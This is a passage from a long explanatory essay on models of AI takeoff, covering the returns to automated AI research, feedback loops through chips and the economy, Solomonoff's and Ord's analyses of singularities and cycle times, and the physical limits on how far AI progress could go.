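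His rate is probably too high. The estimate of how working time is distributed relies on just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. When he includes every task longer than one hour, the estimate drops enough to lower capability returns to about 1.4. The method also assumes that an AI model can do all tasks up to a certain length and none beyond it. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context, unlike much real research. Taken literally, the figures imply that a model with a 16-hour horizon could already do about 88% of the work in AI research.

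The efficiency estimate is even more fragile, because its baseline is so close to 1. Tadepalli averages four measures of efficiency growth that differ widely. Using only the measure based on the falling price of running models, the returns would be 1.36. Another measure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs and separated the improvements that work at any scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. The first kind raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. Using that measure alone, the returns would be about 0.1.

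Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli therefore suggests that governments trying to prevent an explosion should try to slow efficiency gains before capability gains. At baseline, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent one.

His model counts the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power needed to train new models and run experiments. Tadepalli calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so progress could still stall for lack of chips even if both conditions held. The model may also understate the acceleration from AI that surpasses the best human researchers at choosing what to work on. It treats this only as doing an existing task more efficiently, although some forecasters expect it to drive much of the acceleration.

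### Temporary spurts

AI may also speed up only some parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose overall efficiency depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If the computing costs of the two add up, then

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where $A_1$ is the efficiency of the algorithm that AI can't improve and $A_2$ that of the one it can. Suppose each accounts for half the cost at the start. The first doubling of $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by 33%, the second by 20% and the third by 11%. However good $A_2$ becomes, overall efficiency can never more than double, because the other half of the cost remains.

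Progress in such a system could meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at first but no longer meet it a few doublings later. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI will very likely help some parts of model training more than others. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. For example, if kernels (the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip) already use 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency.

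Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little time and computing power to check. An engineer can find out within minutes whether a change makes a model run faster, but may need a large training run to learn whether a new model design is better. Rapid cuts in the cost of running models would therefore be poor evidence of a lasting acceleration unless harder-to-test parts of AI research were speeding up too. Another spurt could follow, since a later AI system might learn to improve the algorithm that was holding the others back.

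### Narrow skills and broad ones

An acceleration could also last without spreading far beyond AI research. The feedback loop requires AI systems that are good at finding better algorithms, but they don't have to be able to run a company, treat patients or negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that improve algorithms "narrow capabilities" and those that raise economic output "broad capabilities".

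Progress in algorithms might improve broad capabilities less and less, for instance because the necessary training data don't exist. Suppose each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency at first brings a 0.8% gain in broad capabilities, and later only 0.2%. If efficiency growth meanwhile accelerates from 20% to 60% a year, growth in broad capabilities falls from about 16% to about 12% a year. AI companies would see their own research accelerate dramatically, even though the capabilities available to their customers would improve slightly more slowly than before.

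A narrow acceleration in AI algorithms would probably spread to mathematics and much of programming, where results are also easy to check, and could change those fields dramatically. Skills learned there might eventually help with work that is harder to check. AI research may itself need some broad capabilities, such as judging which problems matter or what users will find valuable. If so, weak progress in those capabilities would slow the feedback loop too, and the acceleration in algorithms would fade.

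## Feedback through chips, factories and the wider economy

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold the stock of chips fixed. But AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, and the income it brings in could pay for both. Each of these adds a feedback loop, so AI progress might accelerate even if better software alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

### Three loops in making AI

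Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one feedback loop through software, one through chip technology and one through chip production. The probabilities in the table are judgements by Forethought's researchers.

| Loop | Work that AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
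|---|---|---|---|
| Software: better algorithms, data and training methods | research and engineering at AI companies | about three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology: more computing power from each chip | research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production: more chips | all labour, from mining the raw materials to running the factories | years to build new factories | about 80% |

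Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip design is also mostly desk work, but much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and engineers have to test their designs on physical hardware. Chip production would probably come last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has advanced more slowly than the rest of AI.

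The probabilities apply only once AI does all the work in a loop. They also leave out regulation and conflict, so Forethought considers the overall chance of acceleration to be lower. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) sets out the rough estimates of the returns to research, $r$, that the probabilities are based on. For software, it uses Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2.

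For chip technology, Forethought starts with a historical $r$ of about 5, which compares computing power per dollar with all the inputs to hardware research. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs, which lowers $r$ to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double it to 6. Forethought then lowers it to 4 because the easiest improvements are made first, and somewhat further because present chip designs are approaching their limits. Most of these steps are guesses, which may be why Forethought gives a probability of only 65% despite a central estimate so far above 1. The starting figure also includes any gains from other industries as if they came from chip research.

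In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so $r$ is about 1 before anyone improves the design. Any improvement in robot technology raises $r$ above 1, while scarcer raw materials lower it. Forethought points out that innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

When several loops run together, their $r$ values add. Suppose $r$ is 0.6 for software and 0.7 for chip technology, so neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone. Ten doublings of cumulative research double software efficiency 6 times and chip performance 7 times. Together they allow 13 doublings in the number of AI researchers, so each round of research supports a larger one.

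Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent and any one were enough for acceleration, Forethought's probabilities for the individual loops would give 82.5% and 96.5%. Its combined estimates are lower because the loops share weaknesses. For example, if extra computing power stops making AI more intelligent, both chip loops weaken, and if extra intelligence doesn't help much with research, all three weaken.

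### Output that pays for research

AI can also speed up its own development by making the economy richer. Companies that produce more can spend more on chips, laboratories and AI research, which raise output again. This loop works like Kremer's, except that machines take the place of people.

Tom Davidson made this comparison in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) and argued that AI could restart the acceleration that ended with the demographic transition. According to the literature review *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson gave a probability of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. At that rate, output doubles about every 2.6 years.

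How much the economic loop helps depends on how much of ordinary production machines can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give a condition for this, building on work by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Let output be

$$Y = A K^{\alpha}$$

where $K$ is capital, $\alpha$ is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and the human workforce is constant. If people invest a fixed share of output, capital eventually grows in proportion to output. Setting $K$ proportional to $Y$ and solving gives

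$$K \propto A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ at one-third, roughly its present value, 1% better technology leads to 1.5% more capital. If machines do all the research, research effort also rises by 1.5%, which speeds up discovery by $1.5\lambda$%, while research gets $\beta$% harder. In general, growth accelerates if

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha} > \beta \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad r > 1-\alpha$$

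The economic loop therefore lowers the threshold for $r$ from 1 to about 0.67. The US economy as a whole has an $r$ of 0.25 to 0.3, which is still far too low. For the threshold to fall to that level, $\alpha$ would have to rise to between 0.7 and 0.75, so machines would have to take over more than half of the work that people do in ordinary production.

The wider economy could also supply data. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may depend on what people and firms learn from work such as treating patients or running a factory. A huge number of AI researchers would then run short of new information unless the economy grew too.

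### Growth with several stocks

Forethought's rule of adding $r$ values is a special case of a more general condition. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means superexponential, whereas Davidson's 2021 report used the word for growth of 30% a year.

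We can check the condition by listing how strongly each stock speeds up its own growth and that of every other stock. Here is an invented example with two stocks.

| | Effect of 1% more software | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| On the rate of software progress | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| On the rate at which chips accumulate | +0.4% | +0.7% |

Each entry is an elasticity, like the growth exponent $p$, and already allows for diminishing returns. If chips stayed constant, software would grow with an exponent of 0.8, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last. If software stayed constant, each doubling of chips would take 23% longer than the last. But if both stocks rise by 1%, software progress speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, and chip growth by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1%. Both rates of progress rise by more than the stocks do, so the proportional growth rates rise too. When the two stocks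 grow in step, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last.

The 1.1 is the table's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table multiplies a particular mix of increases while keeping its proportions the same. Here the mix is equal percentage rises in software and chips, but in most tables one stock grows faster than the other. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

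When two stocks each have an effect on themselves below 1, the eigenvalue is above 1 if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which the self-effects fall short of 1. Here the cross-effects give 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the shortfalls give 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the eigenvalue is above 1. Halving both cross-effects cuts their product to 0.03 and the eigenvalue to 0.93, and growth then slows down. If chips did nothing for software, the eigenvalue would be only 0.8, however much software helped chipmakers.

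Burtsev's example of two laboratories that benefit from each other's improvements follows the same arithmetic. Economists used eigenvalues long before models of AI takeoff existed. Sandberg describes input-output models, which list how much each industry buys from every other. If industries in these models reinvest everything they produce, the economy grows exponentially at a rate that depends on the largest eigenvalue. In the AI example, the eigenvalue instead determines whether growth speeds up.

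### A singularity in six years?

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues applied their condition to estimates of research returns from Bloom and colleagues' data and from studies of AI algorithms. They found that explosive growth would require AI to automate only 13% of tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has had high returns.

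In Davidson and colleagues' best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. They note that automating only slightly more than the threshold share has a much weaker effect, and output could then take many decades to become infinite.

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks, so no task can become a hard bottleneck. If machines do 13% of the work under that assumption, a millionfold increase in machine labour raises output about sixfold, and further increases keep raising it. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of machine labour could raise output by more than about a third. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important. They find that explosive growth can still happen if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough,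 but the six-year simulation doesn't model whether it would. They call their result "a statement about possibility", which seems right. Cunningham and colleagues list estimating the conditions for acceleration with economic feedback as work still to be done.

The calculation also assumes that growth has been limited by a shortage of researchers as ideas got harder to find. A forum post, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, argues that Bloom and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish this, because entrepreneurs may replace a product with a new one once it becomes too hard to improve. Extra AI researchers might then spread across more products, as in the growing-variety models, without improving any of them faster. This objection is reasonable for consumer goods but less convincing for AI software and chips, where a single improvement can help research in every other industry.

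### Machines that build machines

Rapid economic growth doesn't require AI to do research. Hanson made this argument in a 2001 working paper on the economics of machine intelligence, which treats machines that can do human jobs as a kind of capital. A new human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, but copying a trained AI system takes only as long as building the hardware to run it. Sandberg likewise concludes that growth would become extremely rapid if minds could be copied, whether as AI or as brain emulations.

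Trammell and Korinek use Hanson's reasoning to argue that full automation will eventually happen if machines can do every job at some cost. Suppose a machine could already replace any worker but cost 20 times as much. If wages rose 2% a year and the machine's price stayed the same, replacing workers would become profitable after about 150 years. If the price also halved every two years, it would take only about eight. Progress in AI could therefore bring full automation much sooner, but rising wages alone would eventually make it profitable.

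Once machines can do all the work in production, including building more machines, they can multiply without any further invention. If each robot builds half a robot a year, the number of robots doubles in less than two years. If the technology also improves, growth can become superexponential. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

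A fixed supply of land and other natural resources slows this down but still allows very fast growth. In the version of the model that follows Hanson, the long-run growth rate is the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to natural resources. If technology improves by 1% a year and that share is 5%, output grows by 20% a year. Without automation, output grows by about 1.5% a year with the same technological progress.

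Automating research alone has a less certain effect. If $r$ is one-third, as in the whole economy, and the population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth in technology rises only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Technology could still grow rapidly for a while before settling at that rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. The stock of these chips has doubled about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would provide enough to run 640 million AI researchers.

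These results don't rule out a software intelligence explosion, since $r$ may be much higher for AI software than for the whole economy. But they show that growth theory gives weaker support to machines improving themselves, which most people associate with AI takeoff, than to machines building more machines. A temporary burst of automated research could also lead to permanently faster growth if it helped engineers develop robots that can do the rest of the work.

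### Objections to explosive economic growth

**Regulation.** Governments could stop companies from building the necessary factories and power stations, or require people to stay in charge of certain work. One reply is that countries would have strong incentives not to. If a country with 5% of world output grew at 30% a year while the others grew at 3%, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined after about 13 years. However, no country makes advanced chips on its own. Forethought names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the places that would probably be involved if AI improved chip technology, so a few governments acting together could slow that loop considerably. Restricting the software loop would be harder, because it needs no new factories.

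Energy, minerals or land might run short well before output reached extreme levels. Trammell and Korinek answer that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the earth's surface as people use, and rare earths are common, though in low concentrations. But if energy use grew by 30% a year, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 32 years.

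The reassuring figure for income also comes from a period of slow growth. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that replacing energy with other inputs is hard over short periods but gets easier over long ones, as people replace old equipment and find new supplies. Explosive growth would leave little time for these adjustments, so resource shortages seem more likely to slow a takeoff than to prevent one.

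Tasks that people want done by people could slow growth. Parents may want a human to look after their children, and sports fans may have little interest in watching robots. Trammell and Korinek add religious services and human oversight of AI. Suppose people spend a fifth of their income on such services, which don't grow at all, while everything else grows by 30% a year. Total output would then grow by about 24% a year. If the services took 90% of spending, which could happen as other goods got cheaper, growth would fall to 3%.

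A preference for human company could keep measured economic growth low while technology advanced very quickly. Nobody minds whether a human makes a chip or operates a mine, so this preference doesn't interrupt the loops that produce better AI. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar case in which machines reproduce rapidly but production of consumer goods still depends on workers. The stock of machines would be enormous and growing, but people would become richer much more slowly.

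**Slow investment.** Even very productive machines multiply slowly if their owners spend most of the income. If machines earn a return of 30% a year and their owners reinvest a fifth of it, the stock of machines grows by only 6% a year. If they reinvest two-thirds, it grows by 20%. Saving could rise or fall, because high returns make saving more attractive but also let people reach a given level of wealth while saving less. Income would also shift from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more, but the saving rate could fall if most of the capital belongs to retirees who want to spend their wealth.

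Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop superexponential growth once machines can replace workers and keep improving. This rules out lower saving as a permanent barrier, but investment could still respond slowly. Companies also have to expect a profit, and if AI makes each invention obsolete too soon, they may stop investing in research before growth becomes explosive.

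When Trammell and Korinek last revised their paper, in September 2025, economic growth wasn't accelerating, information technology's share of capital wasn't rising sharply, and machines were still complementing workers more than replacing them. They caution that these statistics would give little warning of a growth explosion that started in research. A surge that began with robots and factories would be easier to see coming, because firms would first have to buy the machines.

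## Delays in the feedback loop and physical limits

Most of the models so far assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, researchers have to wait for an experiment to finish, a model to train or a factory to open. One of the earliest mathematical models of AI takeoff shows how much these waits matter.

### Machines that speed up their own research

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. In a simplified version of his model, people double the speed of computers every two years, and then machines take over the research. Each time computer speed doubles, the machine researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. These times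 add up to four years in the limit, so in the model computers become infinitely fast four years after machines take over.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because chipmakers need that long to produce the new chips. The first five doublings end after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. At year 4, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed grows 16-fold a year. With a minimum of one month, they would be 64 times as fast as at the start by year 4. By year 5, they would be about 260,000 times as fast, compared with 512 times under the three-month minimum.

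In Solomonoff's full model, $L$ is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and $V$ is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Society spends $s$ a year on new machine researchers:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = sV, \qquad \frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = kL$$

The equation on the right is Romer's, with computing power in place of technology, so doublings never get harder to achieve. Solomonoff set $k$ at 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays at its original size. Combining the equations gives

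$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{k}{2}(L^2 - 1) + s$$

The squared term produces a singularity for any positive level of spending. At $s = 1$, one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and $L$ becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a hundredth of that spending, $L$ becomes infinite after about 21 years. Solomonoff's paper gives 4.62 years for $s = 1$, and Sandberg repeats that figure, but integrating the equation directly gives 4.52.

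Solomonoff expected 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain to cost $100 million by about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give $s = 0.1$ and a singularity after 11 years. He thought that "infinity is a bit high" but that the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in that time. In his equations, it reaches that size only six weeks before the singularity, when computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks. No chipmaker could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips that quickly. Solomonoff noted that past doublings had needed radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and that it was a matter of faith to expect undiscovered ones to keep arriving.

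The roboticist Hans Moravec later tested how far he could weaken such assumptions without losing the singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, started with computer speed rising exponentially with knowledge, so that $V = e^A$. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, then

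$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 1 + V$$

and there is a singularity. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people do, progress is only 10% faster than it would be without them, but the singularity is less than seven years away. When the contributions are equal, it is two years away.

Moravec considered $V = e^A$ too optimistic, because new inventions often make older ones obsolete instead of multiplying their benefits. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, which could happen if both the number of computers and the speed of each were proportional to knowledge, the model again produces a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he extended this result to computing power proportional to any power of knowledge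 above 1.

In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that diminishing returns would set in and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Jones's parameters $\beta$ and $\lambda$ represent roughly these effects, but neither accounts for the time between making an improvement and being able to use it.

### Ord's theorem

Ord builds this delay into the model. He uses the term "generation time", as in studies of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, for the time needed to go once around a feedback loop. In an ordinary growth equation, the generation time is effectively zero because a gain in $A$ immediately speeds up progress.

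Suppose $dA/dt = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1. With continuous growth, $A$ becomes infinite at time 1. If improvements instead arrive in steps, each taking one unit of time and adding $A^2$, $A$ is only 2 at time 1. It then grows to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million after the fifth step. This growth is much faster than exponential, but $A$ stays finite after any finite number of steps because each step adds a finite amount.

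A singularity therefore requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time. If cycle $n$ takes time $T_n$ and raises $A$ by $\Delta A_n$, Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \ \text{is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

He calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many cycles take a finite total time. If cycle $n$ takes $12/n$ months, the first ten cycles take about 2.9 years and the first thousand take about 7.5, but the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If cycle $n$ takes $12/n^2$ months, infinitely many cycles fit into 20 months.

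The condition on $A$, that it must grow without bound, is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount each cycle is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. But larger gains can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly.

Solomonoff's simplified model meets both conditions, because each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. In the power-law growth equation, all superexponential growth leads to a singularity. But if the generation time has any minimum above zero, there is no singularity, even if each gain is far larger than the last. Ord therefore regards superexponential growth without a singularity as the default for AI feedback loops.

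AI development doesn't actually proceed in neat generations, since a company can improve its algorithms while it trains its next model. The argument still holds if progress is continuous but depends on the level of technology some time earlier:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}(t) = f\big(A(t-T)\big)$$

With a fixed delay $T$, this equation can also give superexponential growth but no singularity.

Doubling times alone are not enough to identify which kind of growth is happening. Suppose each step in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 takes a month. The first doubling takes the whole month, while the fifth month, which starts at 1,806, contains almost eleven doublings, or about one every three days. The doubling time approaches zero even though every step still takes a month. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for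 later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

### Very fast growth without a singularity

Ord's result matters less for safety than it might seem, because a process with a singularity can be much slower than one without. In one of his examples, $A$ is multiplied by $2^A$ in each cycle, and cycle $n$ takes $1/n$ units of time. If $A$ starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four cycles, or just over two units of time, but the process has no singularity. In another example, cycle $n$ adds $1/n$ to $A$ and takes $1/n^{1.01}$ units of time. $A$ reaches infinity after about 100 units of time, but the first million cycles raise it by only about 14.

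Ord acknowledges that faster progress could cause trouble even without infinite growth. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Safety research, company decisions and legislation would have less time to respond.

The theorem is more useful for finding where an acceleration would level off. Suppose each cycle improves AI by 20%, the first cycle takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum cycle time, infinitely many cycles fit into ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, the growth rate stops rising after about nine years. At year 10, AI is about 400 times as capable as at the start, and from then on it improves ninefold a year.

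Ord finds it plausible that AI progress will start as exponential growth driven by human research, speed up as AI shortens each cycle, and settle into a much faster exponential when the cycles can't get any shorter. Progress would finally slow as AI approaches a ceiling. The shortest achievable cycle would determine the top speed. People could deliberately set a minimum length, for example by requiring three months of safety tests before an AI system may build its successor. If each three-month cycle improved AI by 50%, AI would still improve fivefold a year.

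### Training and retraining

For software, the most obvious delay is training. In early 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put a leading model's training run at about three months and the gap between new frontier models at one to two years. In 2026 companies release new versions every few months, though these aren't necessarily trained from scratch.

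In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought starts from the estimate that, with AI doing all the research, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If retraining is included, developers must also halve the length of a training run to double the pace. They can use one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

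In the growth equation, a pace that doubles after every $N$ doublings of $A$ corresponds to

$$p = 1 + \frac{1}{N}$$

When retraining raises $N$ from five to six, $p$ falls from 1.20 to about 1.17. In a more extreme case, retraining raises $N$ from one doubling to two, and $p$ falls from 2 to 1.5. The exponent stays above 1 however large $N$ is, so in this analysis retraining slows the acceleration but never stops it.

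That conclusion assumes training runs can keep getting shorter forever, which Ord questions. Training consists of many steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Using more chips at once shortens each step, but only up to a point. Once developers reach the shortest practical run, the acceleration Forethought describes would level off, unless they found improvements that don't need a new run.

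Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs still take 100 days. At that moment, software efficiency is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
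|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly triples the time when the first run takes 100 days and doubles it when the first run takes 30 days. The delay is larger than in the simple calculation because developers haven't had time to shorten their training runs before the acceleration begins. If AI takes over research gradually, developers will probably have shortened their runs by then.

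Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools and prompts, making it cheaper to run, or training it a little further. Eth and Davidson likewise think there are ways around both months-long training and costly experiments. Ord doubts that the quickest methods alone can bring large improvements. For example, an AI system could redesign the software around its own model within seconds, but if the model never changed, the gains would probably soon run out.

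### Which delays could AI shorten?

Feedback loops that involve hardware are slower. The durations in the table are approximate.

| Step | Recent duration | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training experiment | hours to days | design and analysis | the computation |
| Training a leading model | about three months | the algorithms, so that less computation is needed | steps that have to run in sequence |
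| Making a batch of advanced chips | about three months | scheduling and finding faults | hundreds of processing steps in sequence |
| Building a chip factory | two to four years | planning, and later construction by robots | installing and adjusting the equipment |
| Developing a new kind of chipmaking machine | decades | design and simulation | building and testing prototypes |

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Researchers began working in the 1980s on using extreme ultraviolet light to print chips, the method now used for the most advanced ones, and the first chips made this way reached customers around 2019. AI could have shortened much of the thinking, but engineers would still have had to build the light sources and mirrors and find out why they failed.

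As in the weak-link models, the slowest steps limit how short a cycle can get. Suppose a new AI system takes 12 months to develop, with six for research, three for training and three for testing and release. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle still takes 6.6 months. Cutting training to one month as well reduces the cycle to 4.6 months, three of them for testing and release.

Adoption can be slower still. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors didn't drive half of the machinery in American factories until around 1920, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release in 2022. Slow adoption delays the feedback loops that depend on income from customers or on factories elsewhere in the economy, but it doesn't directly delay AI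 research if AI developers use their own systems first.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* similarly finds it plausible that automated research would make AI systems much better very quickly, but questions whether those systems could then develop radical physical technologies within a couple of years. AI might shorten the delay by directing human workers before capable robots exist. *The industrial explosion* suggests that companies could introduce this quite quickly in principle, though regulation and people's willingness to adapt would affect the pace.

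### How far away are the limits?

Even a loop with no delays would eventually run out of possible improvements. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), another rough note, estimates how much improvement remains possible.

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Number of doublings |
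|---|---|---|
| Better software | a trillionfold | 40 |
| More efficient chips, with present technology | 200-fold | 8 |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit (includes the 200-fold) | about 3 million-fold | 21 |
| More chips, using solar energy on Earth | about 300,000-fold | 18 |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | another billionfold | 30 |

The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. Forethought assumes that a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ calculations over a lifetime of learning, while a future leading AI model will need $10^{29}$ for its training. If the calculations are equally useful, matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden estimate that better learning material and freedom from the brain's biological constraints could multiply efficiency by a further ten thousand to ten billion. The combined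 estimate ranges from a billionfold to a quadrillionfold gain, with a trillionfold in the middle.

This is a weak basis for a precise number, because the lifetime figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years over which evolution shaped the brain's methods of learning. The brain may show that very efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers could discover how to do it with a reasonable amount of work.

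The estimate for chips rests on firmer physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At ordinary temperatures, one joule can erase at most about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits. If each calculation erases ten bits, the limit is $3 \times 10^{19}$ calculations per joule, compared with about $10^{13}$ for the chips of early 2025. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed this limit. The practical limits of present chip designs are much closer to current performance. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that by some measures progress has already stalled or will soon reach those limits.

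Forethought estimates that AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. AI's share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about 18 doublings. AI's electricity use has grown since early 2025, but even a tenfold rise would use up only three or four of those doublings.

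Limits on storing information are even more remote. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold given its size and energy. For a one-kilogram object with a radius of one metre, the bound is about $10^{43}$ bits. A 20-terabyte hard drive weighs a little less than a kilogram and stores about $10^{14}$ bits.

### Why a distant ceiling has little early effect

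A ceiling $K$ can be added to the growth equation in the same way as in logistic growth:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

When $A$ is a thousandth of the ceiling, the extra term slows progress by only 0.1%. With $p = 1.5$ and growth starting at 5% a year, $A$ rises from 1 to 100 in 36 years without a ceiling. A ceiling of 1,000 delays this by about four and a half months, and a ceiling of 1 million by about three hours. The growth rate keeps rising until $A$ reaches a third of the ceiling. Early data are therefore almost no use for estimating the ceiling, and the existence of a ceiling is weak evidence against a fast start.

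However, the equation assumes that the ceiling has almost no effect until $A$ gets close to it. Research could instead get steadily harder all the way up. Suppose software has room for 40 doublings and the returns to research, $r$, start at 1.2 and fall by an equal amount with each doubling, reaching zero at the ceiling. Then $r$ drops below 1 after about seven doublings. A software intelligence explosion would stop accelerating after improving software about a hundredfold, even though the ceiling was a trillion times the starting point.

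Delays can also determine how long the growth takes. If software followed the simplified Solomonoff pattern, with doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on, all 40 doublings would fit into four years. If each doubling took at least one month, the doublings would take almost seven years, and with a minimum of three months, almost 13.

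## How takeoff models arrive at different speeds

Published takeoff speeds range from hours to decades, partly because forecasters make different guesses about returns, bottlenecks and delays, and partly because they measure different things. Some measure how fast world output grows, and others measure how long it takes to get from one AI system to a much better one.

### Measures of speed

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* proposed a test based on world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate, so even a slow takeoff would transform the economy.

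Extremely rapid growth can count as slow under this test. With a growth exponent of 2, as in Kremer's model, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and becomes infinite eight years after the four-year doubling began. Any hyperbola with an exponent up to 3 also counts as slow. The test mostly measures how abruptly growth speeds up, and therefore how much warning people would get from the economy.

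In 2023 Tom Davidson defined takeoff speed by what AI can do, whether or not any firm uses it. He counts the time from when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could perform all of them.

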